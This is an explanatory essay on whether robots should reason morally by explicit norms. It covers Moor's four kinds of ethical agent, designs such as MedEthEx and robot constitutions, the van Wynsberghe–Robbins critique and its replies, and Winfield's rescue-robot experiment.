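# Should robots reason morally by explicit norms? The objections and the replies

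## What it means for a robot to reason morally by explicit norms

Machine ethics is the study of how robots and software might behave acceptably when no person is directing them. The field took shape around a symposium in 2005, and many of its researchers want robots to hold explicit moral norms and consult them before acting. A norm is a rule or principle about what an agent ought, may or must not do in given circumstances. Critics object that a robot with explicit norms may still behave badly, that it may only appear to reason morally, and that whoever controls its norms may use it to do harm. Defenders reply that a robot without explicit norms is just as easy to misuse, and that other people can at least see, dispute and correct a stated norm. These arguments depend on what it means for a robot to hold a norm "explicitly", which the literature defines in more than one way.

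### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) set out the vocabulary that most of the debate uses. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone meant them to. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine is one because it hands over the right sum, checks that the account can cover it and often caps the day's withdrawals.

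An *explicit ethical agent* has general principles or rules of conduct that it adjusts to fit different situations, and it can work out a reasonable resolution when they conflict. Moor's example is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose brains carry three ranked laws (do not harm humans, obey them, protect yourself). Normal adult humans are the standard example of a *full ethical agent*, which makes the same sort of judgments and also has consciousness, intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something) and free will.

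The word "ethical" in these labels doesn't imply approval, since Moor's scheme also allows for implicit *unethical* agents, such as a computer that a virus has set up to send spam. The four kinds of agent are also unevenly spaced. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *how ethical is your ethical robot*, rates the step from watch to cash machine as fairly small, the step to explicit agents as much bigger, and the remaining distance to full agents as a huge gulf.

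On Moor's account, Asimov's robots act *from* ethics, while the cash machine merely acts *according to* it. Kant drew a similar line between acting from duty and acting in accordance with duty. His example of the latter was a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because it is good for business. The cash machine also does the right thing without acting from duty, though it has no self-interested motive. As Formosa and Ryan explain in *Making Moral Machines*, its programmers coded it to dispense the correct amount, and nothing in it represents honesty.

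Moor did not think a machine needs to be conscious to reason morally by explicit norms. A chess program is not conscious, but it plays well because it gets the right information about the board and processes it properly. Moor saw no reason why ethics should be different, though critics see several.

*Artificial moral agent* is the usual name in the literature for a machine that makes moral judgments without real-time human input. Formosa and Ryan reserve the term for explicit and full agents. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), in which eight contributors answer the same critics one by one, extends it to implicit agents in its summary. The narrower use is more helpful because nobody in this debate objects to implicit agents such as safe cash machines.

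### How norms get into a machine

Programmers can work *top-down*: they pick a moral theory or a set of rules and code it. Utilitarianism is the obvious candidate, because it already looks like arithmetic. In 2005 the computer scientist Michael Anderson, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and a colleague described how to do it. For each available action, the program takes every person affected and multiplies the intensity of their pleasure or displeasure (on a scale from 2 to −2) by how long it will last and how probable it is. It then adds up the results:

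total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

The right action is the one with the highest total. The sum is easy to compute once the inputs are known, but Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) point out in *Why Machine Ethics?* that an action's consequences have essentially no end, so no computer could calculate the total faithfully. They add that the principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions, or none at all. A programmer who prefers rules to sums also has to choose between hard constraints, which the machine must never violate, and soft ones, which it may stretch for other goals.

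*Bottom-up* methods have the machine generalise from judged cases instead of applying a theory. In 2006 Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and letting die, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable according to motive and consequence. The network then gave plausible verdicts on many new cases. Guarini doubted that moral reasoning could consist only of this kind of generalisation, because people sometimes have to revise their first verdicts, and he thought they seem to need principles to do so.

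*Hybrid* methods start from principles and learn the rest. The clearest early example is the Andersons' medical adviser, MedEthEx. Its builders gave it three duties from medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, and respect the patient's autonomy. These duties often conflict and come without a ranking, so the program had to learn one. The builders used a single type of dilemma, in which a patient refuses a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. They scored each option from −2 to +2 on each duty, which yielded 18 possible cases. From four of these, plus the same four with the options reversed, the program derived a rule that gave the right answer in the other 14. Under this rule, the health worker should challenge a refusal if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any harm or a severe loss of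 benefit.

The score of fourteen out of fourteen is less impressive than it sounds, because the builders took the "right" answers from their own reading of one book's discussion of such cases, assuming bioethicists would agree with it, and there were only 18 possible situations. Still, the result shows that a machine can extract a usable, readable norm from examples.

Formosa and Ryan cite the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" for armed robots as another hybrid. The governor treats the laws of war as fixed constraints, and a second module can update them after the event, but only to make them more restrictive.

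### A patient refuses her medicine

The Andersons then put the learned rule into a prototype for elder care, which reminds a patient to take medicine and determines when a refusal is serious enough to report to a doctor or other overseer. The following comparison of the two kinds of robot uses the same task and the Andersons' rule, with invented numbers.

An implicit robot might follow an instruction to remind the patient at 9.00, remind her again every fifteen minutes, and alert the doctor at the third refusal. It follows the same instruction for every medicine, so if she keeps refusing, it always alerts the doctor at 9.30.

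The explicit robot needs more information from the doctor beforehand. For each medicine, the doctor enters the greatest harm that missing it could cause (none, some or considerable) and how many hours that harm takes to arrive, and then the same for the benefit lost. In this example, "some" counts as 1 and "considerable" as 2. Each level rises evenly over time, but the robot counts it only when it reaches a whole number. Suppose painkillers have left the patient muddled, so her refusal is not fully autonomous. The robot then uses the learned rule to choose between respecting the refusal and alerting the doctor.

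| Medicine | Effect of missing it | Fixed reminder rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin | No harm; some benefit lost over 24 hours | Alert at 9.30 | No alert |
| Heart drug | Considerable harm within 8 hours | Alert at 9.30 | Alert at 13.00 |
| Bone drug | No harm; considerable benefit lost over 24 hours | Alert at 9.30 | Alert at 9.00 next day |

For the heart drug, the robot sends an alert after four hours, when the harm reaches 1, because under the rule any harm is enough. It never sends one for the vitamin, because the lost benefit stops at 1 and the rule requires a severe loss. If the patient is clear-headed and knows what she is refusing, the robot sends no alert in any of the three cases, including the heart drug. Many relatives would object to that, but they could at least find out in advance by reading the rule.

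A sceptical engineer will point out that the robot would behave in exactly the same way without norms if someone worked out the last column on paper and stored the times in a table. The difference is that a person, rather than the robot, would then have applied the norms. Alejandro Rosas, a contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, describes such machines as sets of instructions of the form "if the facts are p, do x". Ethical principles lie behind the instructions, but "the robot does not use such principles, only the programmers do." Rosas thinks this is enough for a machine with a narrow job.

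The two designs differ in how they are updated. When a fourth medicine arrives, the explicit robot needs a doctor's estimate of its effects, while the table needs someone to make a fresh moral judgment about how long to wait. If the hospital decides that only *severe* harm should override a muddled refusal, one edit to the explicit robot's rule moves the heart-drug alert from 13.00 to 17.00 and shifts every similar case too. With the table, someone has to go through the rows. This suggests a rough test for whether a machine is using a norm: change only the norm and see whether the machine's conduct changes in every case as the new norm requires.

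### Two hard cases

A neural network trained on thousands of moral judgments is hard to place in Moor's scheme. Moor did not mind where a machine's ethics came from and listed training a neural net as one possible route. Formosa and Ryan count such a network as potentially explicit because it can adjust its behaviour to new situations, though they concede that the line between implicit and explicit is sometimes unclear. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) also treats machines that infer their values bottom-up as explicit, but doubts that their decisions amount to human-like moral reasoning. The Andersons, in their part of Poulsen and colleagues, also require a principle that drives the machine's behaviour and that someone can cite afterwards to justify it.

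The Andersons have the stronger argument, at least for this dispute. A network's success on new cases is evidence that it has learned something general, but not that it contains a norm anyone could identify. An owner who dislikes the network's verdicts has no explicit norm to edit, and can only retrain it on other cases and see what results. A defender who says that explicit norms let people dispute a robot's judgments therefore cannot use a network alone as the example.

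A language model that steers a robot under written rules has the opposite problem. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes robots that work under a "constitution", a set of safety rules in ordinary language that the developers place at the start of the model's prompt (the text it receives before it responds). It is hard to imagine more explicit norms, since anyone who can read can find the rules and change them if they have access.

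The model may not use the rule, and this is hard to check because the rule goes in as text and then passes through a network as opaque as any other. If the robot declines to hand a toddler a knife, the written rule may have produced the refusal, or the model's earlier training may have produced it without the rule. Changing the rule and running the case again helps show which, but only for the cases someone has tried. Such a robot is therefore an explicit agent to the extent that changes in its written norms reliably change what it does.

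### A stricter definition

Not everyone is content with a definition that depends on what is inside the machine. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, object that modern systems are too complex and opaque for outsiders to sort in this way, which makes Moor's scheme useless to a regulator. They propose to go by what an observer can establish, and they set two conditions for calling a machine explicitly ethical in a given choice:

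1. Someone has identified which of the available actions count as ethical, using a theory that partly predicts the machine's behaviour and predicts it better than any known rival.
2. Nobody can guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those actions.

Their example is a robotic floor cleaner in a house with stairs and a toddler. If the manufacturer can prove that the robot will never push the child down the stairs, the robot is implicitly ethical. A cleaner that can't reason about toddlers at all is also implicitly ethical, and the parents need to supervise it. A cleaner is explicitly ethical if its behaviour is best predicted by a theory on which pushing toddlers is wrong, although no one can guarantee that it will behave that way. If it does push the child, the question is whether it had a good excuse.

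They also give a formal version, in which P is the set of actions that are in fact permitted, M is the set the machine treats as permitted, and D is the set that count as a malfunction. No permitted action is a malfunction, so P and D do not overlap.

- For an *implicit* agent, everything in M is also in P, everything outside M is in D, and all the actions in M are ethically equivalent.
- For an *explicit* agent, M never splits a group of actions that are ethically equivalent, P never splits a group that the machine treats as equivalent, and at least one action is in neither P nor D.

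The last clause matters most because it allows an explicit agent to do wrong without malfunctioning. No machine can therefore be both an explicit and an implicit agent. In an implicit agent, any action that is not a malfunction is in M, and every action in M is permitted, so an implicit agent can do wrong only by malfunctioning.

This definition excludes much of what others call explicit. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would class a machine that receives a table of utilities and picks the highest as only implicit, along with a vehicle that has Arkin's governor. The care robot above would also fail, because a fixed rule applied to a doctor's numbers is entirely predictable. Formosa and Ryan, by contrast, would call a driverless car a simple explicit agent if it swerved towards the lane with fewer pedestrians because this maximises happiness. Engineers could probably build such a car already.

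The motive for the stricter line is legal. When an implicit agent does harm, the law can treat it as a defective product, like a toaster that electrocutes someone. When an explicit agent does harm there may be no defect to find, and the authors think something closer to a standard of due care has to take over. (Moor's own categories face a similar examination from Czyszczoń (2025), who asks whether they are still any use to regulators under the European Union's AI Act.)

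The stricter definition is a poor fit for the question of whether robots *should* reason from norms, because it requires unpredictability. If an engineer proved that a norm-following robot always obeys its norms, the robot would no longer meet the definition. The Andersons want that proof, or as close to it as they can get, and say they do not want their machines to be able to act unethically. Both sides of the main dispute have in mind Moor's looser sense, in which the robot represents norms and chooses by them.

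### Norm-free does not mean value-free

The alternative is a norm-free robot, one with no explicitly represented moral norms. Its rules can still embody moral views. The fixed reminder rule doesn't mention autonomy or harm, but it embodies a view about both: a patient's refusal should stand for half an hour and then be reported to the doctor, whatever the medicine. Whoever chose the fifteen-minute intervals may have thought hard about them or may have just picked a round number.

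Allen and colleagues observe that until recently designers did not consider how they were building values into their products, and that engineers often find they cannot predict what a complex system will do in a new situation. Hundreds of people in separate teams and companies may contribute to one machine without any of them understanding how the parts will act together. A robot can therefore end up with values that nobody decided to give it. The term "norm-free" describes only what a machine stores and consults. The cash machine and the spam-sending computer are both norm-free, regardless of whose interests they serve or how well they serve them.

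### Out of the laboratory?

In 2019, Winfield wrote in his section of a paper by Poulsen and colleagues that no explicit ethical agents were in real-world use. Only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed. They had limited functions and were built to test ideas about how such machines might work. Commercial development had not started.

That remark predates robots that run on large language models. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of a general-purpose model for controlling robots, describes a system that reasons about safety before it acts. The system also has ordinary lower-level physical safeguards, such as collision avoidance, so it is both explicit and implicit, a combination Moor's scheme allows. The developers also test their models on a benchmark that draws on real-world injury scenarios. Winfield could find this kind of work only in a few purpose-built experiments,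 but a leading AI company is now pursuing it.

The 2019 remark may not be obsolete, for two reasons. First, the norms in question are mostly about not injuring people, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins, the critics whom Formosa and Ryan were answering, define an artificial moral agent as one whose reasoning goes beyond safety and security. By that definition, a robot that follows only safety rules is not an artificial moral agent, however good those rules are. Second, a developer's description of its own model in October 2025 is evidence of what laboratories were building and testing, but it does not establish whether any robot working in a home or hospital in 2026 chooses its actions by consulting a moral norm.

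## Whether safe design is enough

Safe design prevents harm with guards, sensors, limits on what a machine can do and restrictions on where people may use it, so that the machine needs no moral reasoning. Everyone in this debate wants robots to be safe in that sense, but they disagree about whether some robots also need explicit norms. The ethicists Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins think nobody has given a good reason why any would.

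### Who has to prove what

Most earlier critics gave reasons *against* artificial moral agents. Ryan Tonkens, for instance, argued that people will never agree on which ethical theory to program. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, went through the reasons that machine ethicists had given *for* building them. Their overall argument goes roughly like this:

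1. Robots that reason morally would force hard questions on society, such as whether they are responsible for what they do and whether they have rights. Anyone who wants to build them therefore owes society a good reason.
2. None of the reasons that machine ethicists have given is good enough.
3. So commercial development should go no further until they give a better one (hence the moratorium on sales that the two authors propose).

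They announce six reasons but discuss seven under separate headings: inevitability, preventing harm, complexity, public trust, preventing immoral use, better moral judgment than humans have, and a better understanding of morality. Their conclusion lists only six, oddly leaving out preventing harm, the reason most people would think of first.

Premise 2 is hard to establish because it covers seven reasons and every kind of robot, whereas a defender needs only one good reason for one kind of robot. Formosa and Ryan claim little more than that. They agree that most machines should stay as they are, but argue for changing some. They also weaken premise 1, because a car with one simple norm about crashes has no moral status worth worrying about, so its owner can go on treating it as a car.

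Few authors take a side. *Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 review by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, covers ten papers from 2017 to 2024. It classes one as openly in favour (Formosa and Ryan's), two as against and seven as neutral. A single reviewer found the ten papers by following citations, so the count is at best a rough guide to opinion.

Three of the seven reasons bear directly on safe design: inevitability, preventing harm and complexity.

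### Corti and the therapy dog

Some machine ethicists hold that robots with moral reasoning are inevitable, because robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies, where what they do matters morally. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply with a dilemma:

1. A machine in a morally charged setting either has a moral role there or does not.
2. If it has no moral role, it does not need to reason morally.
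3. If someone wants to give it a moral role, that is a choice, and a person could keep the role instead.
4. So the spread of robots into morally charged settings does not make moral reasoning in robots inevitable.

Coffee machines and microwaves in hospitals have no moral role. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt someone, so its trainers make sure that it is reliable around frail people, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. One example offered to show that a person can keep the moral role is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's breathing and speech whether a heart attack is likely. Although lives are at stake, Corti only advises, and the human operator decides what to do.

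The philosopher Fabio Fossa, who contributed to Poulsen and colleagues' paper, objects to premise 1. He thinks designers cannot choose a machine's moral role separately from its task. If a task calls for moral judgment when a human does it, anyone who automates the whole task hands over its moral side too. Corti is no counterexample, because the operator still does most of the job. A fully automatic emergency line would decide who gets an ambulance, and that decision would have a moral side even if the designers ignored it.

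This seems right, but it doesn't show that the machine itself needs explicit norms. Somebody has to deal with the moral side of an automated task, and that could be the designer. Alejandro Rosas, writing in the same paper, thinks that even a Corti that sent ambulances by itself could remain an implicit agent. In his view, once it judged the medical facts as reliably as a person, its designers could build in the few moral rules it needed.

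Responding to premise 2, Adam Poulsen accepts that today's care robots resemble the dog, but says that a dog that understood its patients' values would be better for them. That is no doubt true, but it shows only that moral reasoning is desirable in a companion, not that it is necessary.

The objection to premise 3 is that time and staff are limited. Formosa and Ryan point out that a driverless car in an emergency cannot consult anyone, and Poulsen expects a worldwide shortage of carers. Fossa says that a robot that stopped whenever a moral question came up would no longer be autonomous and would lose much of its appeal. He adds that people always decide whether to automate a task in the first place, but that it would be naïve to expect them to decide on purely moral grounds.

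Even so, explicit moral agents are not inevitable, as Alan Winfield and Poulsen agree. The Andersons say that what they regard as inevitable is autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically, and they would keep humans in charge wherever the ethics is in dispute. In any case, Formosa and Ryan note that something being bound to happen is no reason to want it, so defenders of explicit moral agents lose very little by giving up the argument from inevitability.

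### Guards, sensors and limits

Harm is a better reason. If robots are going to be capable of hurting people, it sounds sensible to give them norms against doing so. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think this misunderstands how people have always dealt with dangerous machines:

1. Machine ethicists want robots to reason morally so that robots will not hurt people.
2. People make dangerous machines acceptable by adding safety features or by limiting where anyone may use them.
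3. The same methods will work for robots.
4. So robots do not need moral reasoning to keep people safe.

We make machines safe through design, such as the sensor on a lift door or the guard over a lawnmower's blades, and by restricting where they are used, as when we keep chainsaws out of nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask machine ethicists who want more than safety to say what it is. Otherwise, they argue, machine ethicists should call the machines "safe" rather than "moral" robots.

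The Andersons reject premise 1. They think ethics is about finding the best action, which may involve doing some harm. For example, a robot looking after a small child might push him over to keep him from running in front of a car. Fossa also imagines a case that involves more than safety. A patient who is gravely weakened but of sound mind decides to stop eating. Her robot carer goes on feeding her, gently and without injuring her. No force sensor would register a problem, but most people would think the robot was doing her a serious wrong.

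Nobody disputes premise 2. Formosa and Ryan's reply is to premise 3, and they name three kinds of case in which safety does not settle what a robot should do:

- **Harm through inaction.** A safe robot will not push you into a river, but it will not try to pull you out either.
- **One person's safety against another's.** A car may be unable to avoid hitting somebody, and a robot triage nurse may have more patients than medicine.
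- **Safety against another value.** A robot built only for safety would try to make a patient take her medicine every time, whatever she wanted.

They add that a robot should make such a choice only where leaving it to a human is impossible, too slow, too inefficient, or for some other reason unnecessary or inappropriate. "Impossible" and "too slow" are reasonable, but "too inefficient" could cover any job that a hospital would rather not pay a nurse to do.

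One answer to these cases is to build better robots. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, whom Formosa and Ryan quote, say that a robot that cannot rescue everyone needs to be more capable rather than more ethical. This is often good advice, since a car with better brakes will face fewer choices about whom to hit. But it does not help the triage nurse, because a more capable robot still has the same amount of medicine to hand out.

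### Safety first, then values

Poulsen thinks robots can combine safe design with moral reasoning. His example is an autonomous wheelchair with proximity sensors that force it to stop when something is close in front. The sensors are ordinary safe design, but the wheelchair can also let an impatient user take over the steering and speed, because the user values independence. If the user is about to hit someone, the wheelchair locks the controls and goes back to driving itself. The robot makes ethical choices only within the limits set by safety.

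Poulsen would not give every care robot this freedom. He thinks a surgical robot should have none, because interrupting an operation to make ethical decisions could harm the patient. He also reports a study with 102 participants in which a care robot that adapted to its user's values proved acceptable and usable. This is evidence that people like such robots, but not that the robots prevent harm.

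The arrangement works for the wheelchair because a collision would hurt other people, and few would defend a user's freedom to hit them. It works much less well for Fossa's patient. If preventing physical harm always outranks her wishes, the robot will keep feeding her. Designers could avoid this by defining "safety" narrowly, as not running into people or gripping them too hard, and leaving starvation to the ethical part of the system. But then somebody has to make a moral decision about which harms count as safety matters, and the rule "safety first" doesn't settle that.

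### AlphaGo on the open road

The argument from complexity starts from the engineer's inability to foresee everything. Robots are becoming too complicated for anyone to predict in new situations, so they need norms to guide them when the designer's foresight runs out. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins draw a different lesson:

1. Designers cannot predict what a complex machine will do in a new situation.
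2. This is a moral problem only where the machine could do harm.
3. People can restrict the machine to settings where it could not.
4. So unpredictability is a reason to restrict the setting rather than to give the machine norms.

Their example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its designers may not know what move it will make next, but this doesn't matter because its moves don't hurt anyone.

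The Andersons reply to premise 1 that norms remedy unpredictability. A robot whose every action follows from a known principle should behave well even in situations nobody foresaw, if it applies the principle correctly. Winfield doubts the whole argument. He says that all robots are somewhat unpredictable because the world is, so complexity gives no special reason to build moral robots.

Rosas accepts premise 2 and uses it to identify which machines are dangerous. AlphaGo is harmless because it knows nothing except Go. A machine is dangerous if it can find out facts about anything and move about freely but does not know that harming people is bad.

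Premise 3 is the weak one. Formosa and Ryan object that a car is useful only where it could hurt people, so the only sure way to restrict it is to leave it in the garage, and then we would lose any lives that driverless cars might save. Robbins has since proposed "envelopment", which means building a controlled environment around the machine. A dishwasher, for example, works inside a box, so it doesn't hit anyone. The equivalent for cars would be zones with special signs and markings, closed to pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Formosa and Ryan answer that human drivers would still endanger everyone outside the zones, and that even inside them a car could break down in front of another or an animal could get through the barrier.

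The drawbacks of envelopment are the stronger half of that answer, though this depends on the cars being safer than human drivers. Breakdowns and stray animals mostly require good brakes. The difficulty is more basic for care robots, because the patient is the unpredictable element in the room and the robot cannot work in a space that excludes the patient.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also consider the comparison with humans, who are unpredictable too. They say that society restricts people, for instance by imprisonment, and that most of us assume a stranger will not intentionally hurt us. Erica Neely, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, calls this a double standard, because society locks up only those who have broken its rules and does not assume the worst of everyone else. She has a point, but people have a lot of experience with strangers and almost none with new robots, so some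 extra caution seems reasonable.

### Roombas, cats and kettles

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz argues that any everyday situation can become morally charged. Designers build in precautions for the situations they think of, but robots will also meet situations that nobody foresaw. For example, if a cat jumps onto a stationary robot vacuum cleaner, the vacuum may start up and frighten the cat, which leaps off and sprains its ankle. The vacuum learns nothing from this because it cannot detect that it did any harm. Scheutz thinks a ban on autonomous robots is unrealistic, and that the only other way to minimise such harm is to build robots that can recognise morally charged situations and reason about them.

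Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that if every machine capable of harm needed moral reasoning, nearly every appliance would have to be a moral agent. Industrial robots can injure and kill people. If harm includes the loss of personal data, anything with an internet connection can also do harm, so televisions, fridges and kettles would need moral reasoning too. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins regard this as absurd, and Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only needs to be safe.

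The objection is fair to some of Scheutz's wording but not to his main idea. He is writing about machines that choose between actions, which a kettle does not do. Scheutz (2017), in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, also states the demand more narrowly, as moral competence for cognitive systems that will work in human social settings. Ben Byford, who hosts a podcast on machine ethics, is willing to accept something closer to the conclusion that the objection treats as absurd. He points out that household devices usually connect to a central hub, so a single moral program there could serve all of them. That would be cheaper than putting one in each device, but it is hard to see how it would improve a kettle.

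The cat is a poor example for a different reason. A norm against hurting animals would not have helped, because the vacuum hadn't detected the cat. Adding a weight sensor or making the vacuum start slowly would have helped.

His case of the patient in pain is much better. A care robot must consult a remote supervisor before giving any drug. Its patient is in agony and asks for a painkiller that the robot knows is harmless in this case, but the wireless connection is down. The robot must either break its rule or let the patient suffer needlessly.

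Scheutz uses such cases to argue that small fixes are not enough. He begins with a robot that follows a simple rule, "in situation S, do action A", and patches it step by step. *Imp* denotes the set of forbidden actions.

1. If A is sometimes wrong, check first: in S, do A only if A is not in *Imp*. But then the robot may do nothing, and doing nothing may also be wrong.
2. So put inaction in *Imp* where necessary, and have the robot pick the best permitted action: the action with the highest utility (the robot's numerical score for how good an action is) among those that are available in S and not in *Imp*.
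3. If every available action is in *Imp*, nothing is left to pick. The robot could fall back on the highest-scoring action overall, but its scores may reflect battery life and speed rather than who gets hurt.
4. So add moral costs to the scores. Now someone must decide how moral costs trade against ordinary ones. A robot might leave a badly wounded man where he is and phone for help, because carrying him to hospital would use too much energy.

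In step 1, the robot already checks a list of forbidden actions before it acts. If that list includes moral prohibitions, the robot is an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. Scheutz's argument therefore counts against *simple* explicit norms as much as against safe design. He proposes human-like moral competence as the remedy but admits it is still unclear what that consists of.

### Are crash dilemmas common enough to matter?

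Formosa and Ryan rely heavily on the case of a car that must choose whom to hit. They concede that safer cars will meet such choices less often but give no figures, so the effect of scale can only be illustrated with an invented rate. If a car met one real dilemma in every million years of driving, no owner would ever need to think about it, but a fleet of ten million cars would still meet about ten a year, and that many possible deaths would be worth a regulator's attention.

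The cars might still not need to reason about them. People can make a choice in advance if it recurs across a fleet and the car would have few options and no time. Rosas argues that the law should specify what cars must do in a crash and that engineers should build the answer in, leaving the car to work out only the facts. Formosa and Ryan reply that a human driver can only react by instinct, whereas a car may have time to take moral considerations into account. But the programmers had far longer to consider them. The car can add information about the particular crash, though Scheutz doubts that it could get the numbers it would need in time.

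Crash dilemmas are thus a fairly weak example for the defenders, even though they are the best known. Formosa and Ryan's other examples are less dramatic but probably far more common, since patients often refuse medicine.

### Could fixed rules handle the rest?

Designers can write a rule for any case they have thought of. For harm through inaction, a home robot could call an ambulance whenever someone falls and does not get up. For triage, a robot could follow a severity scale that doctors have agreed on. For Scheutz's patient in pain, designers need only add a clause letting the robot give any painkiller on a pre-approved list once the supervisor has been unreachable for ten minutes. A competent designer might well have thought of a broken connection. None of these rules requires the robot to represent a moral norm, and neither did the fixed table of alert times for the patient who refused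 her medicine.

So fixed rules could handle all three of Formosa and Ryan's cases in a robot with a narrow job. Formosa and Ryan are right that safety alone does not decide these cases, so someone must make a moral choice, though it need not be the robot.

The approach gets harder as the robot's job gets broader. Suppose a household robot has 50 tasks, 200 kinds of object to handle and 20 facts about the people present that could matter, such as an allergy or a crawling baby. These numbers are fairly modest, but they already give 50 × 200 × 20 = 200,000 combinations, even if only one of the facts holds at a time. Nobody is going to write a table that long, so the designers will want broader rules, such as "do not give people food that could harm them", and will leave the robot to work out what this means for peanuts and for the guest who has just arrived.

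But a rule like that is a norm, and the robot would be using it to choose its actions. The rule can be as fixed as the table, with a legislature or a manufacturer deciding every word and the robot unable to change it. Designers are therefore choosing whether to store the norm itself or only the list of actions that follow from it, and the list is practical only while it is short.

### Robots with many tasks

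Rosas makes the same point in terms of what a robot knows. In 2019 he thought designers could still do the moral thinking for healthcare robots, as they do for cash machines. He saw one possible exception: a robot that had to make a patient feel cared for, somewhat as a friend does, might need some moral reasoning of its own. Robots in general would need it once they could learn about any subject and move around freely. They would then know about harm to themselves and to others, and Rosas thinks it would be unwise to build them without also giving them the knowledge that harm is bad.

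Developers have since begun work on robots of roughly this sort. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's report before the one on version 1.5, says that robot safety has historically meant avoiding obstacles, moving stably and limiting the force of contact. It adds that a general-purpose robot also needs "semantic action safety", which means respecting safety constraints in open, unstructured surroundings where the right action depends on what things are and what people use them for.

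Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, explain why ordinary guards struggle with this. To avoid collisions, engineers mathematically define a set of unsafe physical states and keep the robot out of it. No such set is available for the rule against handing a whole blueberry to a one-year-old, because the danger depends on how babies eat, and they can choke on whole blueberries. Sinha and colleagues call listing every constraint of this kind "infeasible". A lawnmower's guard works without any understanding of danger, but they suggest that automatic guardrails for generalist robots may need to be "safety generalists", with as broad an understanding of safety as the robot's range of tasks requires.

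Restricting the setting runs into the same difficulty. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, give the example of a robot told to pick up a chainsaw and cut off a table leg. That may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. People can keep chainsaws out of nurseries, but a robot that does both jobs has to judge for itself when the instruction is acceptable.

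None of this shows that the robot must use explicit norms. Sinha and colleagues are open to methods that learn safety constraints from data, and a robot could learn to keep blueberries away from babies without storing a rule about it. Such a robot would use neither explicit norms nor a designer's table, and it is the best remaining option for someone who thinks safe design is enough.

Sermanet and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. They asked AI models whether various instructions were undesirable, and with the best set of written rules the models agreed with human judgments 84.3% of the time, more often than with no rules. The wording mattered too, since automatic amendments raised agreement under one set of rules from 68.7% to 80.6%. Written norms therefore seem to add something to what a model has already learned. But even with the best rules, the models disagreed with people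 in roughly one case in six, and judging instructions on a test is easier than acting well in a kitchen. The evidence is also not fully independent of the argument, because Anirudha Majumdar co-wrote both papers.

By van Wynsberghe and Robbins's definition, most of these would still be safe robots rather than moral ones. That classification gets harder to defend as the norms extend beyond safety. *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark of how well AI models understand social norms in physical settings, treats safety as one kind of norm among several, alongside privacy, politeness and cooperation, and expects a single action to satisfy some of these and break others. A home robot that meets such conflicts every day will need a way to settle them itself, because its owner will not want to be consulted each time.

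## How robots that follow explicit norms can behave badly

A robot that follows explicit norms can still behave badly. Its norms may conflict or fail to cover its situation. It may get the facts wrong when it applies a sound norm. It may also do wrong by following a bad norm perfectly, even with the facts right.

Miles Brundage argued in a 2014 survey that machine ethics could make good behaviour more likely but never guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. Roughly, the nature of ethics causes the conflicts between norms and the bad norms, while limited computation and a complex world cause the gaps and the mistaken predictions.

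### One robot and two people heading for a hole

The best-known case of conflict comes from an experiment in Bristol. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot, A, an ethical layer. This module simulates A's possible actions, predicts their outcomes and scores them before A moves. A second robot, H, stood in for a human and drove straight towards a "hole", a virtual square 60 cm across that only A could detect. A could save H by getting in its way, because H would swerve to avoid a collision.

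Every half-second the layer simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead. The paper explains the scoring with a simpler version that has four moves and a danger scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
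| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

Under the rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the move that is least dangerous for the human. In this case it moves ahead and to the right and accepts a bump. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom Winfield consulted, pointed out that the rule assumes a consequentialist ethics, in which outcomes determine what is right.

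A avoided the hole every time when it was alone, and it rescued H in every run when H was heading for the hole. The team then added a second proxy, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. The paper reports that in 33 runs, A saved at least one proxy in about 58% and both in 9%. Those percentages fit press accounts that A saved neither in 14 runs, and they imply that it saved only one in 16 and both in three.

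In the failed run the paper describes, the layer gave neither proxy priority, so A tried to rescue both at once and reached neither in time. The layer also made a new choice every half-second without taking the last one into account, so nothing kept A to a decision. When A did succeed, it was mostly by luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the layer sometimes detected danger to one proxy first, and A went after that one. The team could have added a tie-break rule but chose not to because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis rather than an engineering one.

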